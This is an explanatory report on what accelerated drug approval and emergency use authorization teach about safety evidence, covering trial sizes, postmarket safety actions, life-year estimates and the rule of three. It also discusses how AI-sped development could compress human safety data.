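# What accelerated drug approval teaches about safety evidence when AI speeds up medicine

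## What do regulators know when a drug is approved early?

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for metastatic breast cancer because early studies had shown a modest effect on tumor growth. A follow-up trial did not show that the drug lengthened women's lives, and its side effects could be life-threatening. The FDA revoked the approval for that cancer in 2011 (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*).

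Bevacizumab had come through accelerated approval, a route that FDA created in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better, but the company must run a trial to find out. The US also has a quicker route for declared emergencies, which covered the first COVID-19 vaccines. Together, these routes have put several hundred products into use ahead of the usual evidence, and doctors, companies and regulators have seen what happened next. Companies now hope artificial intelligence (AI) will bring medicines to patients years sooner, and these earlier cases can help show which parts of the usual wait produced evidence about safety and which only added delay.

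### The ordinary route

Drug developers begin by testing a drug in cells and animals. *The Drug Development Process*, FDA's overview for patients, says this stage aims to answer basic questions about safety. Animal results help researchers choose doses for the first human volunteers, but *Step 3*, FDA's guide to clinical research, cautions that these results cannot replace studies of how a drug behaves in the human body.

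Phase 1 trials give the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months. These are usually healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs go to patients from the start. Researchers learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and which side effects appear quickly. Phase 2 trials enroll up to several hundred people with the disease, for several months to two years. They add safety data and help researchers plan the larger trials, though FDA considers them too small to show whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials enroll 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and supply most of the safety data. Many drugs never reach phase 3. By FDA's figures, about 70 percent pass phase 1, and about a third of those pass phase 2.

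A phase 3 trial usually has a comparison group, which matters as much for safety as for benefit. Headaches, heart attacks and deaths also happen in people who don't take the drug. A placebo group shows how often they happen in similar people who don't take it, which is called the background rate. Without such a group, a doctor who sees one heart attack in a treated patient can hardly tell whether the drug caused it.

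To approve a drug, FDA must then find that its benefits outweigh its risks and that there is "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress defined that phrase in terms of adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and FDA long asked for two of them by default. In June 2026 the agency issued a new draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads it as making a single trial plus "confirmatory evidence" the new default. Confirmatory evidence here means supporting material, such as trials of related drugs or data on how the disease runs without treatment, and not the confirmatory trial that follows an accelerated approval. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that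 the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials, the trials on which an approval mainly rests, had already fallen from over 80 percent in 1995–1997 to about half in 2015–2017.

A second trial tests the drug in more people, so dropping that trial reduces the safety data even when the first trial is enough to show whether the drug works. FDA acknowledges at the end of its draft that a trial that demonstrates effectiveness may have too few participants, or treat them too briefly, to support a conclusion about safety. The company may then need a larger, longer or additional trial.

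Even a full set of trials leaves some of a drug's risks unknown. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), FDA expects some risks to emerge only when tens of thousands or even millions of people use a product. FDA's *Step 5*, on monitoring after approval, tells patients that it is impossible to have complete safety information at the time of approval. Research therefore continues during ordinary use through pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports and health records to find harms.

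### Accelerated approval

AIDS made this sequence seem intolerable, because patients were dying while researchers waited for trials to show who survived. In October 1988, FDA's *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988) set out procedures to get new therapies to desperately ill people sooner. The agency later approved two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine (the latter in combination with the older drug zidovudine), because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. By then, studies of whether patients actually did better were nearly complete. In December 1992, FDA made this approach a general rule in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992).

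A CD4 count is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use to predict how patients will feel, function or survive without observing those outcomes directly. Tumor shrinkage on a scan is another. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) stresses that correlation alone does not qualify a measurement as a surrogate. The drug has to act on the outcome through the surrogate, so that a change in the surrogate predicts a change in the outcome. The evidence for some surrogates, such as LDL cholesterol for heart attack risk, is good enough to support ordinary approval.

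Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose surrogate endpoints are still in doubt. Under the criteria in FDA (2024), the drug must fill an unmet need in a serious condition. Its surrogate endpoint, or an intermediate clinical endpoint (an early result in patients, short of survival), must be "reasonably likely to predict" an effect on death, irreversible illness or some other clinical benefit.

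One critic of the proposed rule argued in 1992 that an unproven surrogate was only a hypothesis, and that FDA was substituting belief for evidence. FDA replied that the legal standard had not changed, since a company still needed adequate and well-controlled trials showing an effect. The agency repeats in its 2026 draft that accelerated approval requires substantial evidence. FDA is right about the standard, and the proof that a drug shrinks tumors can be as solid as ever, but regulators are still predicting that smaller tumors will lead to longer lives.

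The agency's staff knew how such predictions fail. In the 1992 rule, they cited the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but more patients died. They also foresaw two ways the balance of benefit and risk could be worse than expected. The surrogate might have little to do with how patients fare, or the drug might do less good and more harm than expected, to a degree that only large, long trials could reveal. Their safeguards were a confirmatory trial, which the company must run to verify the benefit, and a faster procedure for withdrawing the drug if that trial fails or the company neglects it. Congress strengthened these powers in 2022.

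By November 2008, FDA had granted accelerated approval to 90 applications. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 79 of them were for cancer, HIV/AIDS or inhalation anthrax. The total had reached 278 by 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, who credit accelerated approval with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, for chronic myeloid leukemia. Cancer has since become the main use. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) examined new drugs with accelerated approval from 2009 to 2018, and 27 of the 32 uses that could be analyzed were for cancers or blood diseases. Accelerated approval suits cancer drugs because a scan can show a tumor shrinking within months, while a difference in survival can take years to emerge.

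FDA also relies on surrogates outside accelerated approval. Wang and colleagues report that most cancer drugs FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 relied on them, although only 29 percent of those approvals were accelerated. FDA may be growing warier of surrogates. In its 2026 draft, it prefers clinical endpoints, which directly measure how patients feel, function or survive, where feasible. Arnold & Porter suggest that this could also signal a change in attitude toward accelerated approval.

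The European Union's counterpart, conditional marketing authorization, lets a company sell a medicine for an unmet medical need based on less complete data than usual. The authorization lasts a year and can be renewed while the company gathers the remaining data.

### Emergency use authorization

Emergency use authorization temporarily permits the use of an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. Congress amended the underlying law in the Project BioShield Act of 2004. An earlier FDA guidance describes the power mainly in terms of attacks on the public or on US forces, but it has turned out to apply far more broadly.

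The procedure has two steps, which FDA, in *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), explains. First the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares that circumstances justify emergency use. FDA then checks each product against four criteria:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective" against it.
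- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists. (An approved drug in short supply counts as unavailable.)

FDA acknowledges that "may be effective" is a lower standard than the one for approval. The evidence can include animal experiments and laboratory work as well as human trials, whereas accelerated approval requires a company to prove at least an effect on the surrogate. The permission is also less secure, because it lapses when the Secretary ends the declaration. A company that wants to keep selling the product then has to seek approval in the ordinary way.

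Because the legal minimum is low, knowing that a product met it reveals little about the evidence behind that product. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 between February 2020 and March 2021. These covered ventilators, tests, drugs, vaccines and a method of decontaminating masks, and they rested on very different kinds of evidence. The power remains in use. The Secretary invoked it in August 2025 against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae feed on living flesh, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page.

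### The size of the evidence

Regulators in Europe, Japan and the US share a guideline for drugs that patients will take for more than six months to treat conditions that do not threaten life. The guideline, ICH E1, is named after the international body that harmonizes drug regulation and appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995). It recommends a safety database of about 1,500 people, counting everyone who took the drug before approval and whose adverse events were recorded. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken the drug for six months and 100 for a full year. FDA's 2005 guidance adds that people who took only a single dose should not count toward the 1,500, because liver damage and blood disorders often take longer to appear.

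According to the guideline, most side effects first appear within a few months. The six-month group is there to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent over time, and to catch delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5 to 5 percent of patients. The one-year group is there because some serious harms may start later still, though the guideline describes the size of this group as largely a matter of judgment. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event in a year, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3 percent, which would still allow 30,000 cases a year among a million users. Under the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterize harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

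Accelerated approvals usually rest on much less evidence. Wallach and colleagues found a median of 164 patients in the pivotal trials for each use, and the trials lasted a median of 10 months. The confirmatory trials had a median of 520 patients and lasted a median of 17 months.

The 164 people in the pivotal trials differ from those in the safety database, which also includes people who took the drug in earlier trials. Some of the 164 may have been in a comparison group and never received it. The 10 months is how long researchers typically followed patients before recording the main result. The median pivotal trial took 37 months from first enrollment to the collection of that result, according to dates in the public trial registry. Safety researchers often measure exposure in person-years, which combine the number of people who have taken a product with how long they took it. Multiplying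 the medians gives a crude estimate of 140 person-years of follow-up in the pivotal trials and about 740 in the confirmatory ones. Even the confirmatory trials, with a median of 520 patients, fall well short of the 1,500 in ICH E1.

None of this breaks a rule, since ICH E1 does not apply to life-threatening disease. For such diseases, FDA accepts smaller safety databases and the greater uncertainty about harms that results. Someone with months to live has good reason to take a risk that someone with mild arthritis should refuse. But ICH E1 calls for more than 1,500 people in some cases, including when the size of a drug's benefit is uncertain because researchers measured it on a surrogate endpoint. The reasoning is that when the benefit is doubtful, there should be less doubt about harm. Accelerated approval tends to combine a doubtful benefit with a small safety database, and the severity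 of the disease has to justify both.

### Three kinds of speed

Drugs can reach patients faster because scientists find a candidate sooner, because regulators review the application sooner, or because regulators approve the drug on less human evidence. People confuse the three partly because they often occur together. Of the 32 uses that Wallach and colleagues analyzed, 28 had both accelerated approval and priority review, in which FDA reviews the application faster.

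If a company discovers a promising molecule in one year instead of four, it can start its trials three years earlier. Those trials can still enroll 1,500 people and follow 100 of them for a year. The drug may be the first of its kind, leaving regulators with no experience of similar drugs to draw on. That is a reason to ask for a larger safety database, but it doesn't reduce the safety data the company has.

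Faster review also leaves the data intact. The STAT news report *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* mentions an FDA program that promises reviews in one to two months. A hurried reviewer may overlook a warning, which is a real drawback, but the warning stays in the file for someone else to find. One small complication is that trials often continue during a review. ICH E1 usually lets a company apply with six months of data and send the twelve-month results later, so a short review could in principle end before those results arrive. The guideline has long addressed this for priority drugs in the US by requiring the twelve-month data in the initial application.

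Approving a drug on less human evidence is different because the missing observations do not exist. If a harm begins in the fourteenth month of treatment, nobody can find it in ten months of data, however good the analysis. If a harm affects one patient in 2,000, a trial of 164 people will most likely include no cases. Better methods can extract more from existing data, and knowledge of other drugs may give researchers reason to suspect a harm, but neither can replace observing this drug in more patients for longer.

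Accelerated approval shows how safety evidence can be lost without anyone intending it. Regulators accepted surrogate measures, such as CD4 counts, as predictions of a drug's benefit. Because surrogates can be measured early and often precisely, trials could be smaller and shorter, so they produced less safety data. A CD4 count may predict survival, but it doesn't reveal the liver injury that a longer trial would have detected.

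AI could produce the same effect by other means. The result would be AI-compressed safety evidence, which is human safety evidence that covers fewer people or a shorter time than usual because AI sped up development or a prediction replaced observation. For example, a company's safety evidence is compressed if it tests a drug in 150 people instead of 1,500 because a model predicts that the drug won't harm the liver. This is true even if the prediction is correct, because 1,350 fewer people took the drug under observation. The evidence is not compressed if the company uses a model to design a molecule in a month and then runs trials of the usual size and length.

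## Are drugs approved early less safe, and what has earlier access gained?

Accelerated approval has existed for more than thirty years, so researchers have been able to study how its drugs fared once they were on the market. Most of their studies count postmarket safety actions, which are steps a regulator takes after approval because of a harm. FDA may add a warning to a drug's label, issue a safety communication or take the drug off the market. A boxed warning is the most serious and prominent warning on a US drug label.

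A safety action means that FDA learned of a harm and responded. It does not show how many patients the drug hurt, and a harm that nobody notices leads to no action. The number of safety actions therefore depends as much on whether harms are discovered as on how dangerous the drugs are.

### Safety actions after approval

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, FDA had taken at least one safety action on 36 of them, or 69 percent. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

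Most of the actions were new entries in the label's "warnings and precautions" section, and 33 drugs received them. Six drugs received a new boxed warning (four already had one at approval), the FDA issued safety communications about four, and two left the market for safety reasons. A drug's benefits often still justified its use after a new warning. Nine of the 36 later received accelerated approval for another use.

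It is hard to say whether 69 percent is high, because the study has no comparison group of cancer drugs with traditional approval, a limitation noted in the paper. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) offers a rough comparison. It followed 214 drugs for rare diseases that FDA approved between 1999 and 2018. Only about a quarter of them had accelerated approval, yet 69 percent of all 214 had safety-related label changes. The match is partly a coincidence, because the orphan drug study counted more kinds of change, including new drug interactions. Still, drug labels often change after approval, whether or not the approval was accelerated.

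Researchers have to use older drugs to make a direct comparison. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) examined 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells, such as antibodies) that FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications, but not ordinary warnings. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. According to MDedge, a medical news service, these 123 actions concerned 71 products, or 32 percent, and the median time to the first action was 4.2 years.

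Downing and colleagues then compared the rates of safety actions across different groups of drugs, adjusting for the drugs' other characteristics. Drugs with accelerated approval had safety actions at a little over twice the rate of the others (rate ratio 2.20, 95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21), according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. The data are consistent with anything from a slightly higher rate to about four times the rate.

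The 32 percent in this study and the 69 percent in the cancer study differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Excluding ordinary warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs in the cancer study (23 percent) had a safety action, and fewer if some drugs had more than one kind. Fricker reports for the news site ecancer that the share was 21 percent among the cancer and blood disease drugs in the older study. The comparison is rough because the newer drugs have mostly had less time to accumulate actions and the older group includes some accelerated approvals. But it gives no sign that serious safety actions have become routine for cancer drugs with accelerated approval.

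A 2017 *BMJ* study by a third group of researchers, Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim, compared safety-related label changes and covered drugs from any of FDA's expedited programs. Mooghali and colleagues cite it as evidence that such drugs have safety actions more often than drugs from the standard route. However, the expedited group combines drugs that FDA approved on less evidence with drugs that it merely reviewed sooner.

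In the study of rare-disease drugs, by contrast, accelerated approval did not independently predict safety-related label changes when Fan and colleagues considered several characteristics together. Two other characteristics did predict them. Drugs for long-term use had label changes at 2.76 times the rate of other drugs in their first five years, and drugs that carried a boxed warning from the start had them at 1.95 times the rate. With only 55 accelerated approvals in the group, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Severe actions were uncommon. FDA added a first boxed warning to eight of the 214 drugs, and only one, the leukemia drug ponatinib, came off the market. Its maker suspended sales in 2013 over life-threatening blood clots, and the drug returned two months later for a narrower group of patients.

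### Why might these drugs collect more warnings?

A drug that injures the liver in one patient in 100 will do so whichever route it took to market, but the route affects when people find out. If a company runs a phase 3 trial with 2,000 patients, researchers will probably notice the liver injuries, and FDA will put a warning on the first label, which does not count as a postmarket safety action. If the company instead wins accelerated approval with a trial of 160 patients, doctors may not recognize the problem until two years later, and the same warning will then count as a postmarket safety action.

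On this explanation, drugs with accelerated approval need not be more dangerous than others. Their early patients take them without knowing about risks that a larger trial would have revealed. This lack of information is bad for those patients, but it is a different problem from an unsafe drug, and we cannot tell from the safety actions alone which problem they reflect.

The higher rate of safety actions among accelerated drugs is hard to attribute to sicker patients. Accelerated approval is for serious conditions, and very sick people have more medical crises, some of which doctors may blame on the drug. But if sicker patients led to more safety actions, cancer drugs should have had the highest rate. In the study by Downing and colleagues, they had the lowest, at 21 percent, compared with 60 percent for psychiatric drugs. Severe illness can also hide a drug's harms, since Fan and colleagues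 suggest that patients with rapidly progressing diseases may not live long enough to experience them. Regulators may also tolerate more toxicity in a cancer drug before requiring a boxed warning.

Unfamiliar mechanisms are a more likely explanation, because doctors have no similar drugs to learn from. Mooghali and colleagues studied 52 cancer drugs, 22 of which were the first of their kind, but did not report safety actions for these separately. Downing and colleagues found that biologics had safety actions at nearly twice the rate of other drugs. If new mechanisms are the main reason, a longer wait before approval would help only if the company used the time to treat and monitor more people.

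Closer monitoring could also raise the count of safety actions, because looking for harms turns up more of them. For 13 of the 52 cancer drugs, FDA required the company to include safety analyses in the studies it had to run under accelerated approval. Twelve of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The pattern was weaker for separate safety studies, which FDA can order under a 2007 law. Of the 38 drugs with such an order, 29 had a safety action, compared with 7 of the 14 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that a study of new drugs more broadly, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, found a similar pattern. When FDA ordered a safety study at approval, the first safety action came in about a third of the time it took for other drugs.

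FDA is more likely to order a safety study when its reviewers are already worried, which weakens these comparisons. The studies may have found harms that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or FDA may have ordered them for drugs that would have had safety problems anyway. Both are probably true to some extent.

What later happened to the 52 drugs supports the monitoring explanation. FDA converted 33 of them to traditional approval, and 26 of those received new warnings and precautions. FDA or the company withdrew the original use of another 11, and only three of those received them. We would expect the reverse if new warnings were a sign of a bad drug. The successful drugs probably went through more trials and reached more patients, which gave researchers more chances to find side effects. A short list of warnings can therefore mean that a drug is safe or just that it has been studied little.

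Regular approval is also an imperfect baseline. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study of two decades of US approvals of cancer drugs for adults. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses, and these also relied on surrogate endpoints. If many drugs with regular approval also had thin evidence, comparing the two routes will understate how much the evidence matters.

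Accelerated approval probably leaves more harms to be discovered during ordinary use, because its trials are smaller and shorter, but nobody has measured this separately from the effects of the drugs' new mechanisms and closer monitoring. The ratio of 2.20 is the best single estimate of the difference in safety actions, but it does not mean that the drugs are twice as dangerous.

### Sixty years of withdrawals

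Harms also emerge late from drugs approved in the ordinary way. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals for products that any country had withdrawn because of harm. Nearly all the withdrawals came between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, at 18 percent, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals.

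The delays were long. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the harm was four years, and the median time from launch to the first withdrawal was ten. Once a report had appeared, the median wait for a withdrawal was three years. (Medians do not have to add up, so the first and last of these figures fall short of ten.)

The first delay reflects how long it took someone to notice the harm, and the second reflects how long regulators and companies took to act. Reports have appeared sooner for more recent drugs, which the review attributes largely to better pharmacovigilance. But for drugs launched after 1960, the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten, and a quick first report did not lead to quick action. Part of the apparent improvement in reporting also comes from the review ending in 2014. A drug launched in 2005 could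 not show a twenty-year delay by then, so only the recent drugs with short delays appear in the data.

Regulators often withdrew products on little evidence. The best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports or something similar for 71 percent of the products, and a randomized trial for only 6 percent. Reliance on case reports fell from 85 percent of the withdrawn products launched in the 1950s to 64 percent of those launched in the 1990s and 35 percent (9 of 26) of those launched from 2000 to 2008. Regulators also disagreed with one another. They withdrew 43 of the products worldwide, but 179 in just one country each.

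The review cannot show whether early approval makes withdrawal more likely, because it includes only withdrawn drugs. It does show that conventional trials have never been enough to rule out harms serious enough to force a drug's withdrawal. Since drugs approved either way have some unknown risks, the right comparison is how many each has.

### Fast reviews and deadlines

Researchers have also asked whether FDA makes worse decisions when it reviews applications faster. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the reviews, and in return FDA has aimed to decide by set dates. For most of that time the target has been six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, this arrangement cut the average review time from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

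In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before FDA's review deadline had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter conceded that the team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said FDA's own records had missed many, and published revised figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original analysis had put the latter figure at 3 percent. The revised percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could noticeably change the comparison.

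A later paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that those drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that FDA staff facing a deadline may cut short the work at the end of a review, when they settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. In a rebuttal, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that the analysis leaves out obvious confounding variables and contains several clear data errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study.

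Downing and colleagues, who used a different set of outcomes, found that drugs approved near the deadline had safety actions at 1.90 times the rate of other drugs. But drugs that FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at only 0.46 times the rate of drugs with longer reviews, which is the opposite of what we would expect if haste were the problem.

The likely explanation is that reviewers spend more time on difficult drugs. They can finish early when the benefit is large and the data are clean, but when they have doubts, they ask the company for more analyses and argue among themselves until the deadline forces a decision. Consistent with this, Doernberg and colleagues found, according to AJMC, that drugs whose reviews took more than 400 days had their first safety action much sooner after approval than other drugs. The long reviews did not prevent these safety problems, but were often a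 sign that reviewers had expected them.

The two groups in Downing's study also overlap, because a priority drug with a six-month deadline can be approved just before it and still take less than 200 days. Multiplying the two rate ratios gives about 0.87 for such a drug, close to the rate for a drug with a longer review that finished well ahead of its deadline. The confidence intervals are wide, but these results don't suggest that a short review is dangerous in itself.

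Joseph Ross, who worked on the study with Downing, told MDedge that the accelerated approval result showed a potential for compromising safety when drug evaluation is "persistently sped up." The study's results support a narrower claim. Accelerated approval, which requires less evidence, was associated with more safety actions, whereas quick reviews were associated with fewer. Slowing every review would do little to help, but if Carpenter is right about deadlines, regulators should be free to miss one when a serious question is still open.

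### Drugs that arrived sooner

Waiting for more evidence also delays a drug's benefits, and even a modest benefit adds up over many patients. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates the gain from approving various cancer drugs a year earlier. Erlotinib, a lung cancer drug, extended median survival by 0.17 years, or about two months. About 153,000 people a year in North America were potentially eligible for it, so approval a year earlier could have given patients as many as 26,000 more years of life in total. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every eligible patient receives the drug. Patients would gain just as much if faster discovery saved the year and the trials stayed the same.

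The best-known successes of accelerated approval are the HIV drugs, the cancer drug imatinib and, more recently, pembrolizumab (Keytruda), which helps the immune system attack tumors. Even researchers critical of the program cite imatinib as a case in which early access substantially improved patients' survival, as Naci, Shahzad and colleagues do in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025). Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that Merck, which makes pembrolizumab, credits accelerated approval with bringing the drug to patients about three years sooner.

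The FDA gives a similar median head start of 3.1 years for cancer drugs in general, according to *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024). Kaltenboeck and colleagues put the median time from accelerated to full approval at almost the same length, 3.2 years. Using this interval as the head start assumes that, without accelerated approval, a drug would have reached patients on the day it won full approval.

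The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it, so the confirmatory trial can take longer, making the head start shorter than it looks. But accelerated approval also lets small companies start earning money earlier, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that some treatments might never have been developed without it, in which case patients would have had no access to them at all.

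Some drugs turned out not to deserve early approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that half of all accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 had converted to full approval. Naci and colleagues followed 90 cancer drug uses that FDA granted accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, FDA had converted 51 of them (57 percent) to full approval, 16 were off the market and 23 were still pending. The conference abstract *Green Light, Red Flags* counts 155 such approvals over ten years, of which 41 percent were still pending and 15 percent had been withdrawn. The pending share is larger than in Naci's study partly because recent approvals have had less time to produce results.

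FDA can convert an accelerated approval to a regular one without evidence that patients live longer. Of the 51 uses it converted in the first group, 25 had that evidence. FDA converted the other 26 based on surrogate endpoints, so both the original approval and the conversion relied on a predicted benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found a similar pattern in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), which looked at 46 uses that had been approved for more than five years. Twenty had improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, 19 had not, and seven had no results yet.

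Patterson and colleagues at the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies support, object to this way of counting. A confirmatory trial usually compares the new drug with the best existing treatment, so a drug that works can still fail to do better. Companies also tend to run these trials in patients at an earlier stage of disease, where a difference in survival is harder to detect. These are good reasons not to call such drugs useless, but there is still no proof that the patients who took them early lived longer than they would have on the existing treatment.

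### Life-years gained

*Life Years Gained From the FDA Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, published by Ágnes Benedict and colleagues in 2024, estimates that the program gained 263,000 life-years across 911,000 US cancer patients from 2006 to 2022. This is the most widely quoted estimate of the program's benefit. According to Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, the company, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the study and carried it out with researchers at Evidera, a consulting firm.

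For 69 treatments whose effect on survival had been measured in trials or other studies, the researchers estimated how much longer patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment. They multiplied this by the number of people who took each drug between accelerated and full approval. According to Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that*, they included drugs that later left the market, and some types of cancer had a net loss of life-years. The total was about three and a half months per patient, and ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years under different assumptions.

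If a drug's benefit is unconfirmed but survival data exist, the model uses the best estimate, even when the difference could be due to chance. If there are no survival data, the model leaves the drug out. Naci and colleagues calculate that this excluded 47 percent of the eligible uses. The total therefore includes no gain or loss from those uses, although patients took the drugs and some may have been worse off. Naci and colleagues also object that the study took its patient numbers from a proprietary database without giving details, and that some of its survival results came from studies that were not randomized.

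Naci and colleagues made their own estimate for Medicare, the public insurance program that covers Americans aged 65 and over. They used insurance claims to estimate how many people had received drugs early for each of the 90 cancer uses, and took the survival benefit from trials, assuming no gain where no survival data existed. They estimated a gain of 76,164 life-years for about 179,000 patients, at an additional cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion.

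Their total is less than a third of the industry estimate, but it covers fewer patients and a shorter run of approvals. Per patient, it comes to about five months, more than the industry study found. The two sides disagree less about the average benefit than their totals suggest. They disagree more about how the benefit varies around that average.

Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the life-years gained in the Medicare estimate: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab for lung cancer. Forty-one of the 90 uses produced no gain, and four appeared to shorten lives. Melanoma patients gained an average of about 19 months, while breast cancer patients gained about 19 days. Nearly half of patients took a drug for a use with no survival benefit, and 17 percent took one for a use that was later withdrawn.

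Estimates for a single cancer can differ far more than the totals do. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* estimates that ten breast cancer therapies added nearly 160,000 life-years among 233,000 patients, or about eight months each. It covers different patients and drugs, but the gap between eight months and 19 days is too large to ignore. When a few drugs provide most of the benefit, the choice of which drugs to include can determine the result.

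A few great successes can justify a program in which most drugs add little, provided that nobody could have predicted which drugs would succeed. But a patient's odds of benefiting depend on the drugs for their own disease. Someone with breast cancer in those years had much worse odds than someone with melanoma, and would have had more reason to wait for better evidence. Naci and colleagues cite research showing that some patients will accept the uncertainty, while others would rather wait to know that a drug extends life.

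None of these estimates measures benefits and harms on one scale. Survival figures include some harms, because a patient killed by the drug during a trial counts as a death in the treated group. They leave out injuries that patients survive, such as heart damage or nerve pain. They also miss fatal harms that are too rare for the trial to detect or that begin after researchers stop following the patients. Naci and colleagues caution that older patients may suffer more from a drug's toxicity than trial participants do.

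## How many people, followed for how long, does it take to detect a harm?

A trial can miss a harm because too few people took the drug, or because researchers stopped following them before the harm appeared. Enrolling more people solves the first problem but often doesn't help with the second.

### When a trial finds no cases

Suppose 164 patients, the median number in the pivotal trials for accelerated approvals, take a drug and none of them has liver failure. Call the true risk of liver failure p. Each patient avoids it with probability 1 − p, so n patients all avoid it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. By convention, statisticians look for the risk at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

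$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With no cases among 164 patients, the limit is 3/164, or 1.8 percent. If a drug caused liver failure in one patient in 55, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no cases among 164 patients. With no cases among 3,000 patients, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000, and with none among 30,000, to 1 in 10,000. The 3 percent figure for 100 patients in the ICH E1 guideline comes from the same calculation.

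Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule of three to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was growing quickly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 5 percent, but not a death rate of 2 percent.

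By the same rule, researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. But researchers can learn little from one case. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* describes a study of a treatment for bleeding. The researchers calculated that 3,800 patients would probably yield one adverse reaction if the rate was 0.079 percent, but they chose to enroll 20,000 because they also wanted to estimate the rate precisely and look for risk factors.

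These calculations assume that researchers notice every case. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. If researchers catch only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n, which is 3.7 percent for 164 patients.

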